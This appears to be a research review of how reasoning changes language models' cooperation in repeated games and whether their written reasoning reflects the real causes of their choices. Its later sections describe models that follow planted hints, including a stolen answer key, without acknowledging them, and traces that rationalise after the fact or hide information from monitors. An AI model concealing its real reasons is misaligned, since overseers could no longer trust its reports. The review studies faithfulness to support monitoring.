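Cooperation differed much more between models than between thinking modes, ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Comparing an older model that doesn't reason with a newer one that does could therefore suggest that reasoning raises or lowers cooperation, depending on the company.

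### How much of the past a model can see

Reciprocity requires memory, so the effect of reasoning may depend on how many earlier rounds a model can see. In *The Memory Curse*, copies of the same open-weight model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds shown in the prompt. The researchers told the models to maximise their long-run total and said that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another. In one condition the models reasoned in up to 500 words before choosing, and in the other they gave only a decision.

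The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no history | Public goods, no history | Public goods, last 2 rounds | Public goods, last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9 → 2.7 | 0.0 → 8.2 | 0.0 → 74.0 | 0.0 → 53.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0 → 47.4 | 16.0 → 4.2 | 49.2 → 43.5 | 13.8 → 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8 → 42.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 79.6 → 75.4 | 9.0 → 4.0 |
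| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 36.0 | 100 → 2.9 | 100 → 99.8 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 54.4 | 100 → 3.8 | 99.6 → 82.6 | 69.7 → 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 → 81.7 | 94.9 → 65.6 | 100 → 74.9 | 100 → 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 37.2 | 33.8 → 11.2 | 99.8 → 99.2 | 100 → 97.9 |

When the prompt showed no earlier rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for all seven models, and the average fell from 97 to 43 per cent. But when the prompt showed just one earlier round, every model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning.

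Models that reasoned cooperated much more when the partner could respond, while most of the models cooperated in either case when they answered directly. The reasoning models' pattern makes sense for players who want points. With no visible history, each round is in effect a one-shot game. Once players can see even one past round, a defection may bring retaliation, which can lose the defector many points when the game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing. However, the prompt makes the comparison less clear, because even with no history it stated that the other player would see the choice in future rounds.

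Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given a history of two rounds and 20.6 per cent when given a history of 80. The researchers' explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both remain in a long history for many rounds.

They also conclude that reasoning generally makes this decline worse, citing drops of 65 to 93 percentage points with a history of 80 rounds, but these figures come from each model's worst game. Across all 28 combinations at that length, reasoning lowered cooperation by about 10 points on average. It lowered the rate in 17, raised it in 4 and made no difference in 7. Gemma contributed in none of the public goods rounds without reasoning and in 53 per cent with it.

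Some models' cooperation fell even when they weren't asked to reason. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent in the decision-only condition, almost as much as when it was asked to reason. But both GPT-OSS models reason by default, so asking for only a decision may not have stopped them from reasoning.

The decision-only results for models shown three earlier rounds look wrong. Gemma contributed in 79 per cent of public goods rounds when it saw three earlier rounds, but in none when it saw two or five. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, to roughly their rate with reasoning. The models may have been reasoning in those runs by mistake, so it's safer to leave those runs out.

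The researchers ran two more tests to find out what drives the decline. In the trust game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the history matters, not just its length. They also paired players who saw 2 rounds with players who saw 80, and in these trust games Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points more often when it saw the short history.

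The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on reasoning traces from the public goods game that focused on long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of history, its contributions rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Its cooperation in the trust game, which was not part of the training, rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent. This shows that reasoning does not always make cooperation break down. It is weaker evidence that the style of reasoning made the difference, because 98 per cent of the selected traces ended in cooperation and Mistral may have learned mainly to cooperate.

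### Whether reasoning makes models more responsive

Two models can have the same average cooperation rate even if one cooperates with everyone half the time and the other always cooperates with reliable partners and never with exploitative ones. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models for this difference. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two were ordinary chat models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

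Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents that were either generous or extortionate. A generous opponent rewards cooperation and often forgives defection. An extortionate opponent cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but takes the larger share of the gains. The researchers subtracted each model's cooperation rate against extortionate opponents from its rate against generous ones.

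| Model | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | +33 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 points |
| Average of the two chat models | −3 points |

Two of the reasoning models clearly treated the opponents differently, but Olmo, also a reasoning model, did not. Llama cooperated more often after an opponent exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

Responding to the opponent did not always earn more points. An extortionate opponent links the two players' scores, so that a player can raise its own score only by raising the opponent's even more. A player who cares only about its own points should cooperate anyway. The reasoning models tended to defect instead, and both sides ended up near the low payoff for mutual defection. People often refuse to give in to extortion too.

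Qwen3-8B sometimes defected when cooperation would have earned it more points. Its traces suggest that this was because it relied on the one-round dominance calculation, which gives an expected 3p points for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, where p is the probability that the opponent cooperates. This calculation leaves out the effect of the current choice on p in later rounds.

To test this explanation, Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. The model cooperated more steadily with generous opponents and still stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. The study's summary table shows a larger improvement for reasoning models, from 29 to 80 points, but it compares the average of all three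 models without the reminder to Qwen alone with it.

In another test, the models played single rounds against strangers who had a public score for past behaviour. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for the chat models. They also cooperated more when they knew that others would see their choice. When the models knew nothing about the stranger's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the chat models 20 per cent. Li and Shirado found the opposite in one-shot games, although here the reasoning and chat models come from different families.

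Larger models without built-in reasoning can still respond strongly to their opponents. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 games of 20 rounds against scripted opponents that varied in reputation, strategy and the facial expression they showed after each round. The models cooperated 74.4 per cent of the time with generous opponents and far less with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with opponents that had a good reputation (58.5 per cent) than a bad one (33.4 per cent).

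The study measures each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation the factor explains after the effects of the other factors are removed. For the opponent's strategy, it was 0.957 for Claude 3.5, 0.717 for GPT-4o and 0.318 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.183 for people. These figures show that models without built-in reasoning are not all as insensitive to the opponent's strategy as the two small chat models in *SODE*. But a value can also be high because a model plays with little randomness, so Claude's higher value doesn't show that it understood its opponents better than people did.

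A second experiment in the same study used Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all of which can reason before answering. These models relied more on strategy and reputation than the older models had, and facial expressions affected their choices only under some conditions. In the last round, some kept cooperating and others consistently defected, whereas the older models had played it much like the earlier rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

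Affonso's three pairs give a closer comparison, and they show no general gain in responsiveness, measured as how much more a model cooperated after its opponent cooperated than after its opponent defected. This difference was almost the same with and without thinking for Claude Haiku (64.2 and 63.4 points) and for Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.5 and 42.9). For DeepSeek, it was much smaller in the reasoning model (27.9 points) than in the non-reasoning model (46.0). The best evidence that reasoning increases responsiveness is therefore the effect of adding a visible history in *The Memory Curse*, where the same models played with and without reasoning.

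### One model with three cooperation rates

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 to 100 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-shot trials but 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. In the 20-round games against scripted opponents, it cooperated between 42.9 and 56.8 per cent of the time.

Gemini cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of opening rounds in Affonso's games, before it had seen any opponent's move, so retaliation can't explain the low rate. Something about the games or the prompts must have contributed to it.

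| | Li and Shirado, one-shot games | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Future rounds | Uncertain | Ten rounds, announced in most games |
| Options | "Give" or "contribute", against "keep" | Random letters |
| Order of options | Cooperation always first | Random |
| Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | 300, 200, 100, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 and three variants |
| Games behind the figure | One at a time | Ten pooled |
| Text before the choice | Not requested | Visible reasoning recorded |

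The labels and order of the options are plausible causes of defection. Announcing the last round could also encourage the model to defect from the first round, if it applies backward induction through every round.

Visible reasoning could also explain why Affonso's results differ from Li and Shirado's. If Gemini 2.0 Flash worked through the payoffs before choosing in Affonso's games, the right comparison is with its thinking version in Li and Shirado's study, which cooperated in 2 to 3 per cent of trials, and the two studies would nearly agree.

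None of these explanations works for every model. DeepSeek-V3 moved in the opposite direction, rising from 3 per cent in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma to 31.0 per cent in Affonso's games. A researcher could find the cause for each model by starting from Li and Shirado's prompt and changing one feature at a time, with visible reasoning allowed in one version and blocked in another.

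## When the choice forms during the reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning can show that reasoning changed a choice, but not when. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed one model's choices sentence by sentence through its reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model leaned towards cooperating before it reasoned and towards defecting afterwards, and its action typically kept shifting until the last 2 per cent of the trace. On exam questions and other tasks with a correct answer, models often settle on an answer much earlier, then write hundreds more words without changing it.

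### Tracking a choice through a trace

Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied an early-answer probe before the first sentence of a finished trace and after every sentence. At each point, they asked the model which action it would take and, separately, which of five types of player the opponent was.

The researchers read the model's probabilities instead of letting it write a reply. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. If the tokens for cooperating and defecting have scores a and b, the probability of defecting is eᵇ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Repeating this at every cut gives one curve for the action and another for the opponent's type.

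In a second test, the researchers looked for sentences that affect later ones. They deleted one sentence, left the rest of the trace unchanged, and recalculated the model's predictions for every later token. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token with and without the deleted sentence. It is zero if the deletion makes no difference. Because a sentence affects nearby sentences more than distant ones, the researchers counted a later sentence as dependent on an earlier one only if the effect was at least eight times the average for pairs the same distance apart.

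They illustrate both tests with round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates. The model restated the prompt in its first ten sentences. At about the eleventh, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, and the probability of the correct opponent type began to rise. Deleting that sentence shifted the model's predictions for later sentences about the opponent. The model then rechecked the history several times, and that probability fluctuated until about halfway through the trace. Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high to the end.

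### From cooperating to defecting

The games used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents with fixed strategies, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt listed up to ten past rounds and gave a 70 per cent chance of another round. It included instructions to consider what the opponent was likely to do and which action best served the model's own long-run interest, but it didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

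| Opponent | Best move | Probability of best move, before → after reasoning | Opponent correctly identified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 0.27 → 0.83 | 2% → 88% |
| Always defects | Defect | 0.34 → 0.94 | 91% → 96% |
| Chooses at random | Defect | 0.32 → 0.87 | 0% → 26% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect | 0.41 → 0.88 | 10% → 21% |
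| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.71 → 0.35 | 49% → 51% |

When forced to answer before reasoning, the model defected with a probability between 0.27 and 0.34 against four of the opponents. Grim trigger is excluded because the best move against it changes during the game. The probability was only 0.34 even against an opponent that defected in every round, so the forced answer hardly depended on the opponent. Reasoning raised the probability against all four by amounts that did depend on the opponent, to between 0.65 against tit-for-tat and 0.94 against the constant defector.

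Reasoning appears to have improved play against four of the five opponents, but the grim trigger result is misleading. The model often defected early, which made grim trigger defect for the rest of the game. The model's later defections then counted as correct by this measure, even though a player who never defected would have earned more.

The model also did not always need to identify its opponent to favour the best move. It recognised the random player in only 26 per cent of rounds but gave defection a probability of 0.87, because defecting is best against any opponent that ignores the player's moves.

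### The opponent first, the action last

For each trace, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the point after which the probability of an answer stayed at its final value. The model's answer about the opponent settled at a median of 29 per cent of the way through the trace for the constant defector, 40 per cent for the constant cooperator, 67 per cent for the random player, 82 per cent for grim trigger and 88 per cent for tit-for-tat. The action settled at a median of 98 per cent.

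The model may favour its final action well before the 98 per cent point. A late rise in the probability of defecting from 0.90 to 0.99 may count as a departure from the final value, even though the model would have defected either way. In the round 14 example, the model favoured defecting from a little over halfway. The point at which the more likely action last changed would be a better guide to when the model made its choice.

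For all five opponents, changes in the model's answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in its action better than changes in its action predicted later changes in that answer. The difference was largest for the two opponents that the model identified most reliably. But the prompt told the model to consider the opponent before its own action, so this order may simply result from the instructions.

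The model generally made better moves when it identified its opponent correctly. Against tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate in rounds where it had identified the opponent and to defect where it hadn't. This doesn't prove that the identification caused the move, because both depend on the history in the prompt. A run of mutual cooperation, for example, could make tit-for-tat easier to recognise and also encourage the model to cooperate for other reasons. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the model's beliefs as guiding the decision rather than as its only cause.

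### How the model loses track of tit-for-tat

Reasoning made the model's moves worse only against tit-for-tat. Cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat, even after a run of mutual defection. A player who returns to cooperation scores 0 once and then 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, while a player who keeps defecting can expect 3.33.

In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat swung between almost 0 and almost 1, then settled near 1 at about sentence 50. At sentence 67, the model went back over its own round 3 defection and began to revise its view of the opponent. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat was almost 0 and the probability of defecting was rising. The model did not reconsider before the trace ended.

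In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong opponent type, the model had given the right one earlier. Since 49 per cent of rounds ended with the wrong type, the model abandoned a correct identification in about 46 per cent of all tit-for-tat rounds. Some of these cases are probably noise, because the model already named tit-for-tat about half the time before it reasoned, and the right answer has many chances to come top briefly when a trace is cut at dozens of points. Counting only identifications that lasted for several sentences would give a more reliable figure.

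The history can also make tit-for-tat impossible to recognise. If both players have defected in all ten visible rounds, the record is equally consistent with tit-for-tat, a grim trigger player that the model has provoked, and a constant defector. By defecting, the model removes the evidence that cooperation would work. The average probability of tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds of the games to 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

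Even with such a history, testing the opponent can be worthwhile. Suppose a player cooperates once, defects in the next round while watching the opponent's move, and then returns to cooperation for good if the opponent cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, this plan has an expected total of 6.93 points, 3.6 more than constant defection. Against the other two types, it scores 1 point less than constant defection. The test therefore raises the player's expected score if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 22 per cent. That chance would be 33 per cent if the three types were equally likely, so uncertainty about the opponent doesn't by itself justify defecting for the rest of the game.

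Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the failure to premature commitment, because the model expressed less confusion in later rounds whether or not it was right. This explanation fits the model's behavior across rounds better than its reasoning within a single trace, where its answer about tit-for-tat settled later than its answer about any other opponent. When opponents were hard to identify, the model spent up to half of its reasoning backtracking and reciting past rounds, which pushed the other steps towards the end.

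### Information that direct answers leave unused

Before reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model barely adjusted its action to the opponent, although the prompt contained the opponent's recent moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar failure in direct answers from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They separate two steps, estimating the opponent's strategy from the observed moves and choosing an action based on that estimate.

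To study the first step, they trained linear probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact about the game from the network's internal activity just before it answers with a single letter. In repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, the probes recovered the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models stated it when asked. But the opponent's first and most recent moves were easier to recover than those in between. The models' revisions to their estimates also followed Bayes' rule less closely as the game went on. By round 10, the correlation between their revisions and the correct ones had fallen below half its starting value.

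The model lost more points in the second step, when it acted on its estimate. In about 95 per cent of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play closed only 34 per cent of the gap in points between random and optimal play, and replying optimally to its internal estimate would have gained 96 per cent of the rest.

Some of this loss must come from simpler problems than a failure to use beliefs, such as a preference for one letter. When payoffs are random, one of a player's two actions is dominant in about half of all games, and in those games the player does not need to predict what the opponent will do. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B.

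A chain of thought could help with the second step by putting the estimate into text that the model can use when it chooses. Sobotka and colleagues tested something close to this by adding the internal estimates to the prompt, which changed the models' actions considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. When the researchers instead altered the internal activity to represent a different opponent strategy, the models' choices in repeated games moved in the expected direction only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Written estimates therefore seem to influence actions strongly, whether or not the model uses them well. This fits the games against tit-for-tat, where the model reached a mistaken view of the opponent in its written reasoning and then acted on it.

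In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between estimates and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Exploitation and punishment beneath the text

The forced answers show only the model's action and its view of the opponent. To look for other concepts, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which turns activity in the middle of the network into a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write. They recorded the top 20 words at each token of every trace and searched them for seven families of words.

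| Family | Examples | Rounds in which it appeared in the readout but never in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Being a victim | sucker, naive, vulnerable | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploiting | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| Risk | risky, gamble, betray | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mutual, mirror, forgive | 2.4% |

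In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. The model had briefly considered tit-for-tat, but then turned to the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and defected. Tirapongprasert and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model used concepts it did not state.

The high percentages don't show that the model hid its motives. The search covered only listed words, so a trace that mentioned an opponent "taking advantage" would be counted as not mentioning exploitation. A long trace also gives a word thousands of chances to enter the top 20. Words for punishment appeared in 70 per cent of trace segments against tit-for-tat, but also in 59 per cent against the constant cooperator, which never punishes, so the game itself may prompt much of this vocabulary, whatever the opponent does. Words for exploitation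 are also ambiguous. They were more common against opponents that the model could exploit than against the constant defector.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens mostly reads single tokens and that its output is noisy in a network's early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the useful range began about 38 per cent of the way through the network. One of the three layers in the round 17 example, layer 8 of 48, is well before that point, though useful ranges may differ between models. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens mathematically and interpret its output as a forecast of the words the model is likely to produce soon. If so, a word in the readout could be an alternative phrasing that the model nearly used.

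Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose testing whether a concept affects the model's choice by removing that concept from the network's activity, but they did not run the experiment.

### Tasks where the answer settles early

Researchers have applied early-answer probes to factual and mathematical questions since at least 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions and more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

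Newer reasoning models write far more, and much of the extra text comes after the answer has stopped changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 per cent of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. The model changed its answer in 2 per cent of cases when it had to pick a software tool, compared with 41 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 81 per cent for questions with a numerical answer.

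Datta and colleagues also found many changes of answer that reversed within three sentences, with about two in each multiple-choice trace from Qwen3-4B. They filtered these out by accepting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences. The same filter could show how often the model in the prisoner's dilemma held a stable, correct view of tit-for-tat before abandoning it.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced the larger Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Between 54 and 64 per cent of the reasoning came after that point, depending on the questions, and half of the traces reached it within the first 36 per cent of their length. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar 41 to 52 per cent across five models, but counts from the first forced answer that matches the final one. By that measure,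 a model that reached an answer, abandoned it and later returned to it would seem to have decided when it first reached it.

Some studies find signs of the answer before the model has written a word. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool. Probes that read the network just before reasoning began scored above 0.9 at separating the two outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the internal activity towards the opposite decision changed up to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the strength of the push. The early activity therefore influences the decision but doesn't always determine it.

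In Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), similar probes also scored above 0.9 on most tasks, including judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. They scored lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, the task on which written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

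Difficulty seems to explain much of the variation. *Reasoning Theater* compares MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, researchers could predict the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal activity almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable from the internal activity and the text at about the same pace. R1 also reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden insight about twice as often per step in MMLU traces where its internal confidence was not high throughout as in those where it was, so these passages are not just for show.

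The repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles the harder questions because the model has to work through a history and compare future payoffs. The model's size may matter too. *Reasoning Theater* tested the same 14-billion-parameter model and found that its answers to MMLU questions became predictable much later than those of the full-sized R1. The model may therefore choose late in the games because it has limited ability to work things out without writing, and a larger model might settle on a choice much earlier in the same game.

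Reasoning also changes answers outside mathematics. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how models interpret the word "some", which can mean "some but not all" or, more literally, "at least one". EXAONE-Deep chose "some but not all" for 61.5 per cent of items after 128 tokens of reasoning, but for only 17.9 per cent by the end. As with tit-for-tat, the model adopted one interpretation and later dropped it, although neither interpretation of "some" is simply wrong.

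In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models chose actions in scenarios where they might act against their own moral judgment. Reasoning about the moral question lowered Llama-3.1-8B's probability of doing so by 0.32 compared with filler text, and 64 tokens of reasoning were enough for a reduction of 0.21. This suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the delay before answering. The games study has no filler-text control, so part of the shift towards defection could come from the length or format of the text.

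### Where the model would stop and where it is heading

A forced answer shows only what a model would choose if it stopped reasoning at that point, which Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) call the commitment in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Their term for what the model is likely to choose if it keeps reasoning is the verdict, which they measure by letting the model continue from the same point several times.

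A model's forced answer can differ greatly from the one it gives after further reasoning. At 90 points where a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence that claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer. The model's forced answer was then correct in only 32 per cent of cases. But when it continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as without the misleading sentence.

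In the prisoner's dilemma against the constant cooperator, the model defected with probability 0.27 when forced to answer before any reasoning, and 0.83 after a full trace. Averaged over these rounds, the chance that the model would defect if allowed to reason was therefore already about 83 per cent before it wrote its first word. Forced answers can't show when defection became the likely outcome in a particular trace. To find that out, the researchers would have to let the model continue many times from each cut.

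In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) produced 100 continuations at each sentence of the same 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning on ten hard math problems. Calculations looked like the most important steps when measured by forced answers, but the continuations showed a larger effect for sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, because the calculations often followed predictably from them. In a game, a sentence such as "I should work out the expected payoffs" might likewise lead the model to defect later without changing its forced answer at that point.

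Sentence deletion has a related weakness, because it measures how removing a sentence changes the model's predictions for text it has already written, not what the model would have written without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues compared a similar method, which stops later text from drawing on a chosen sentence, with having the model write new continuations. The average correlation between the two measures was only 0.20, though it was 0.34 for sentences close together.

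In mathematics, a model that has reached a correct answer rarely loses it by reasoning further. Zhou and colleagues found that 3.4 per cent of the small model's traces held a correct answer early on and ended with a wrong one. The comparable figure for identifying tit-for-tat was about 46 per cent. The studies checked at different intervals, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A model can also check its result in a mathematics problem, whereas ten rounds of play may be consistent with several opponents' strategies.

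Forced answers may be particularly unreliable for the 14-billion-parameter model used in the games. In *Reasoning Theater*, probes of the internal activity of the smaller models trained from R1 became better at predicting the final answer on MMLU, while forced answers did not. If this also happens in games, the model may settle on an action internally before its forced answers reveal it.

The "before reasoning" figures also may not show how the model would choose if prompted to answer directly, because the prompt told it to think step by step and the researchers cut it off before it could. The histories also came from games in which the model had reasoned in every round, so they contain the defections that reasoning produced. A model that answered directly from the first round might have kept cooperating with tit-for-tat and had a different history by round 14. Researchers could test this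 by having the model play complete games against the same five opponents, answering directly in every round.

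## Whether the stated reasoning is the reason for the answer

Even when a model changes its choice late in a trace, after paragraphs about payoffs, those paragraphs can leave out the reason for the choice. Researchers have mostly used exam questions to test for such omissions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted misleading hints in questions for twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in their traces in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In a poker experiment, models almost always took the action they had just announced, but that action sometimes contradicted numbers they had written down. No one seems to have published a hint test in a dominance dilemma, although one would be simple to run.

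### Changing the choice and reporting its cause

The effect of reasoning and its faithfulness can combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each for a player who can keep its points or give them to a partner.

| | Trace reports the cause | Trace omits the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changes the choice | The model gives when it answers directly. When it compares the payoffs in writing, the comparison leads it to keep. | The model gives when it answers directly. While writing, it recognises the game and picks the textbook answer, but it cites only the payoffs. |
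| Reasoning leaves the choice as it was | The model keeps either way because keeping earns more, and its trace gives that reason. | The model keeps either way because it favours the option listed second, but it cites the payoffs. |

The model in the top right cell has to write out its reasoning to reach defection, because it recognises the game only while writing. But its comparison of payoffs doesn't affect its choice. If an experimenter changed the payoffs so that giving earned more, the model would still keep.

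Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has settled on an answer before it reasons, and then writes a justification for it.
- In scaffolding, the model needs the extra text to compute its answer, but the words don't describe that computation.
- In steganography, the model hides information in its wording that a human reader can't see.

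Planted hints can expose post-hoc rationalisation, edits to the reasoning trace can expose scaffolding, and rewording the trace can expose hidden information. Researchers have concluded that no single test detects all three.

According to the literature review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), two studies from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform a task. This gives little reassurance that reasoning is faithful in one-shot dilemmas, because finding the dominant option takes only two comparisons of small numbers, which recent models can make without writing out any reasoning.

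### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

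Young used the same six kinds of hint with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. The hint counts as influential only if the answer changes to that option.
4. For influential hints, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace and judges whether the reasoning depends on the hint.

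The five hints that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers, and Claude judged that 69.7 per cent of the traces acknowledged the hint. Young also used a looser method, searching for keywords first and sending only unclear cases to three other models.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
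| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Nearly every trace mentioned it, but Claude classified only about half as relying on it. A trace can mention that a professor favours option B and then give other reasons for choosing B. Such a trace mentions the cause without presenting it as a cause, so whether it counts as faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness.

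Some of the changed answers may also be unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and it changed 186 of about 6,000 answers. If a similar number changed by chance under every hint, these chance changes would make up 29 per cent of the changed answers for the earlier conversation and 6 per cent for the stolen answer key. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for the earlier conversation from 35.5 to about 50 per cent.

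The same model can also score very differently in different studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of influential hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

How often researchers find an acknowledgement also depends on whether they check the reasoning trace or the final answer. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also found many hints mentioned only in the trace and almost none mentioned only in the answer. Experiments on games often collect just a sentence or two of explanation from the visible reply, where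 an acknowledgement is less likely.

A stricter test is whether the model reports deciding to follow the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. For answers that matched those views, they counted how often the model stated in its trace that it intended to tailor the answer.

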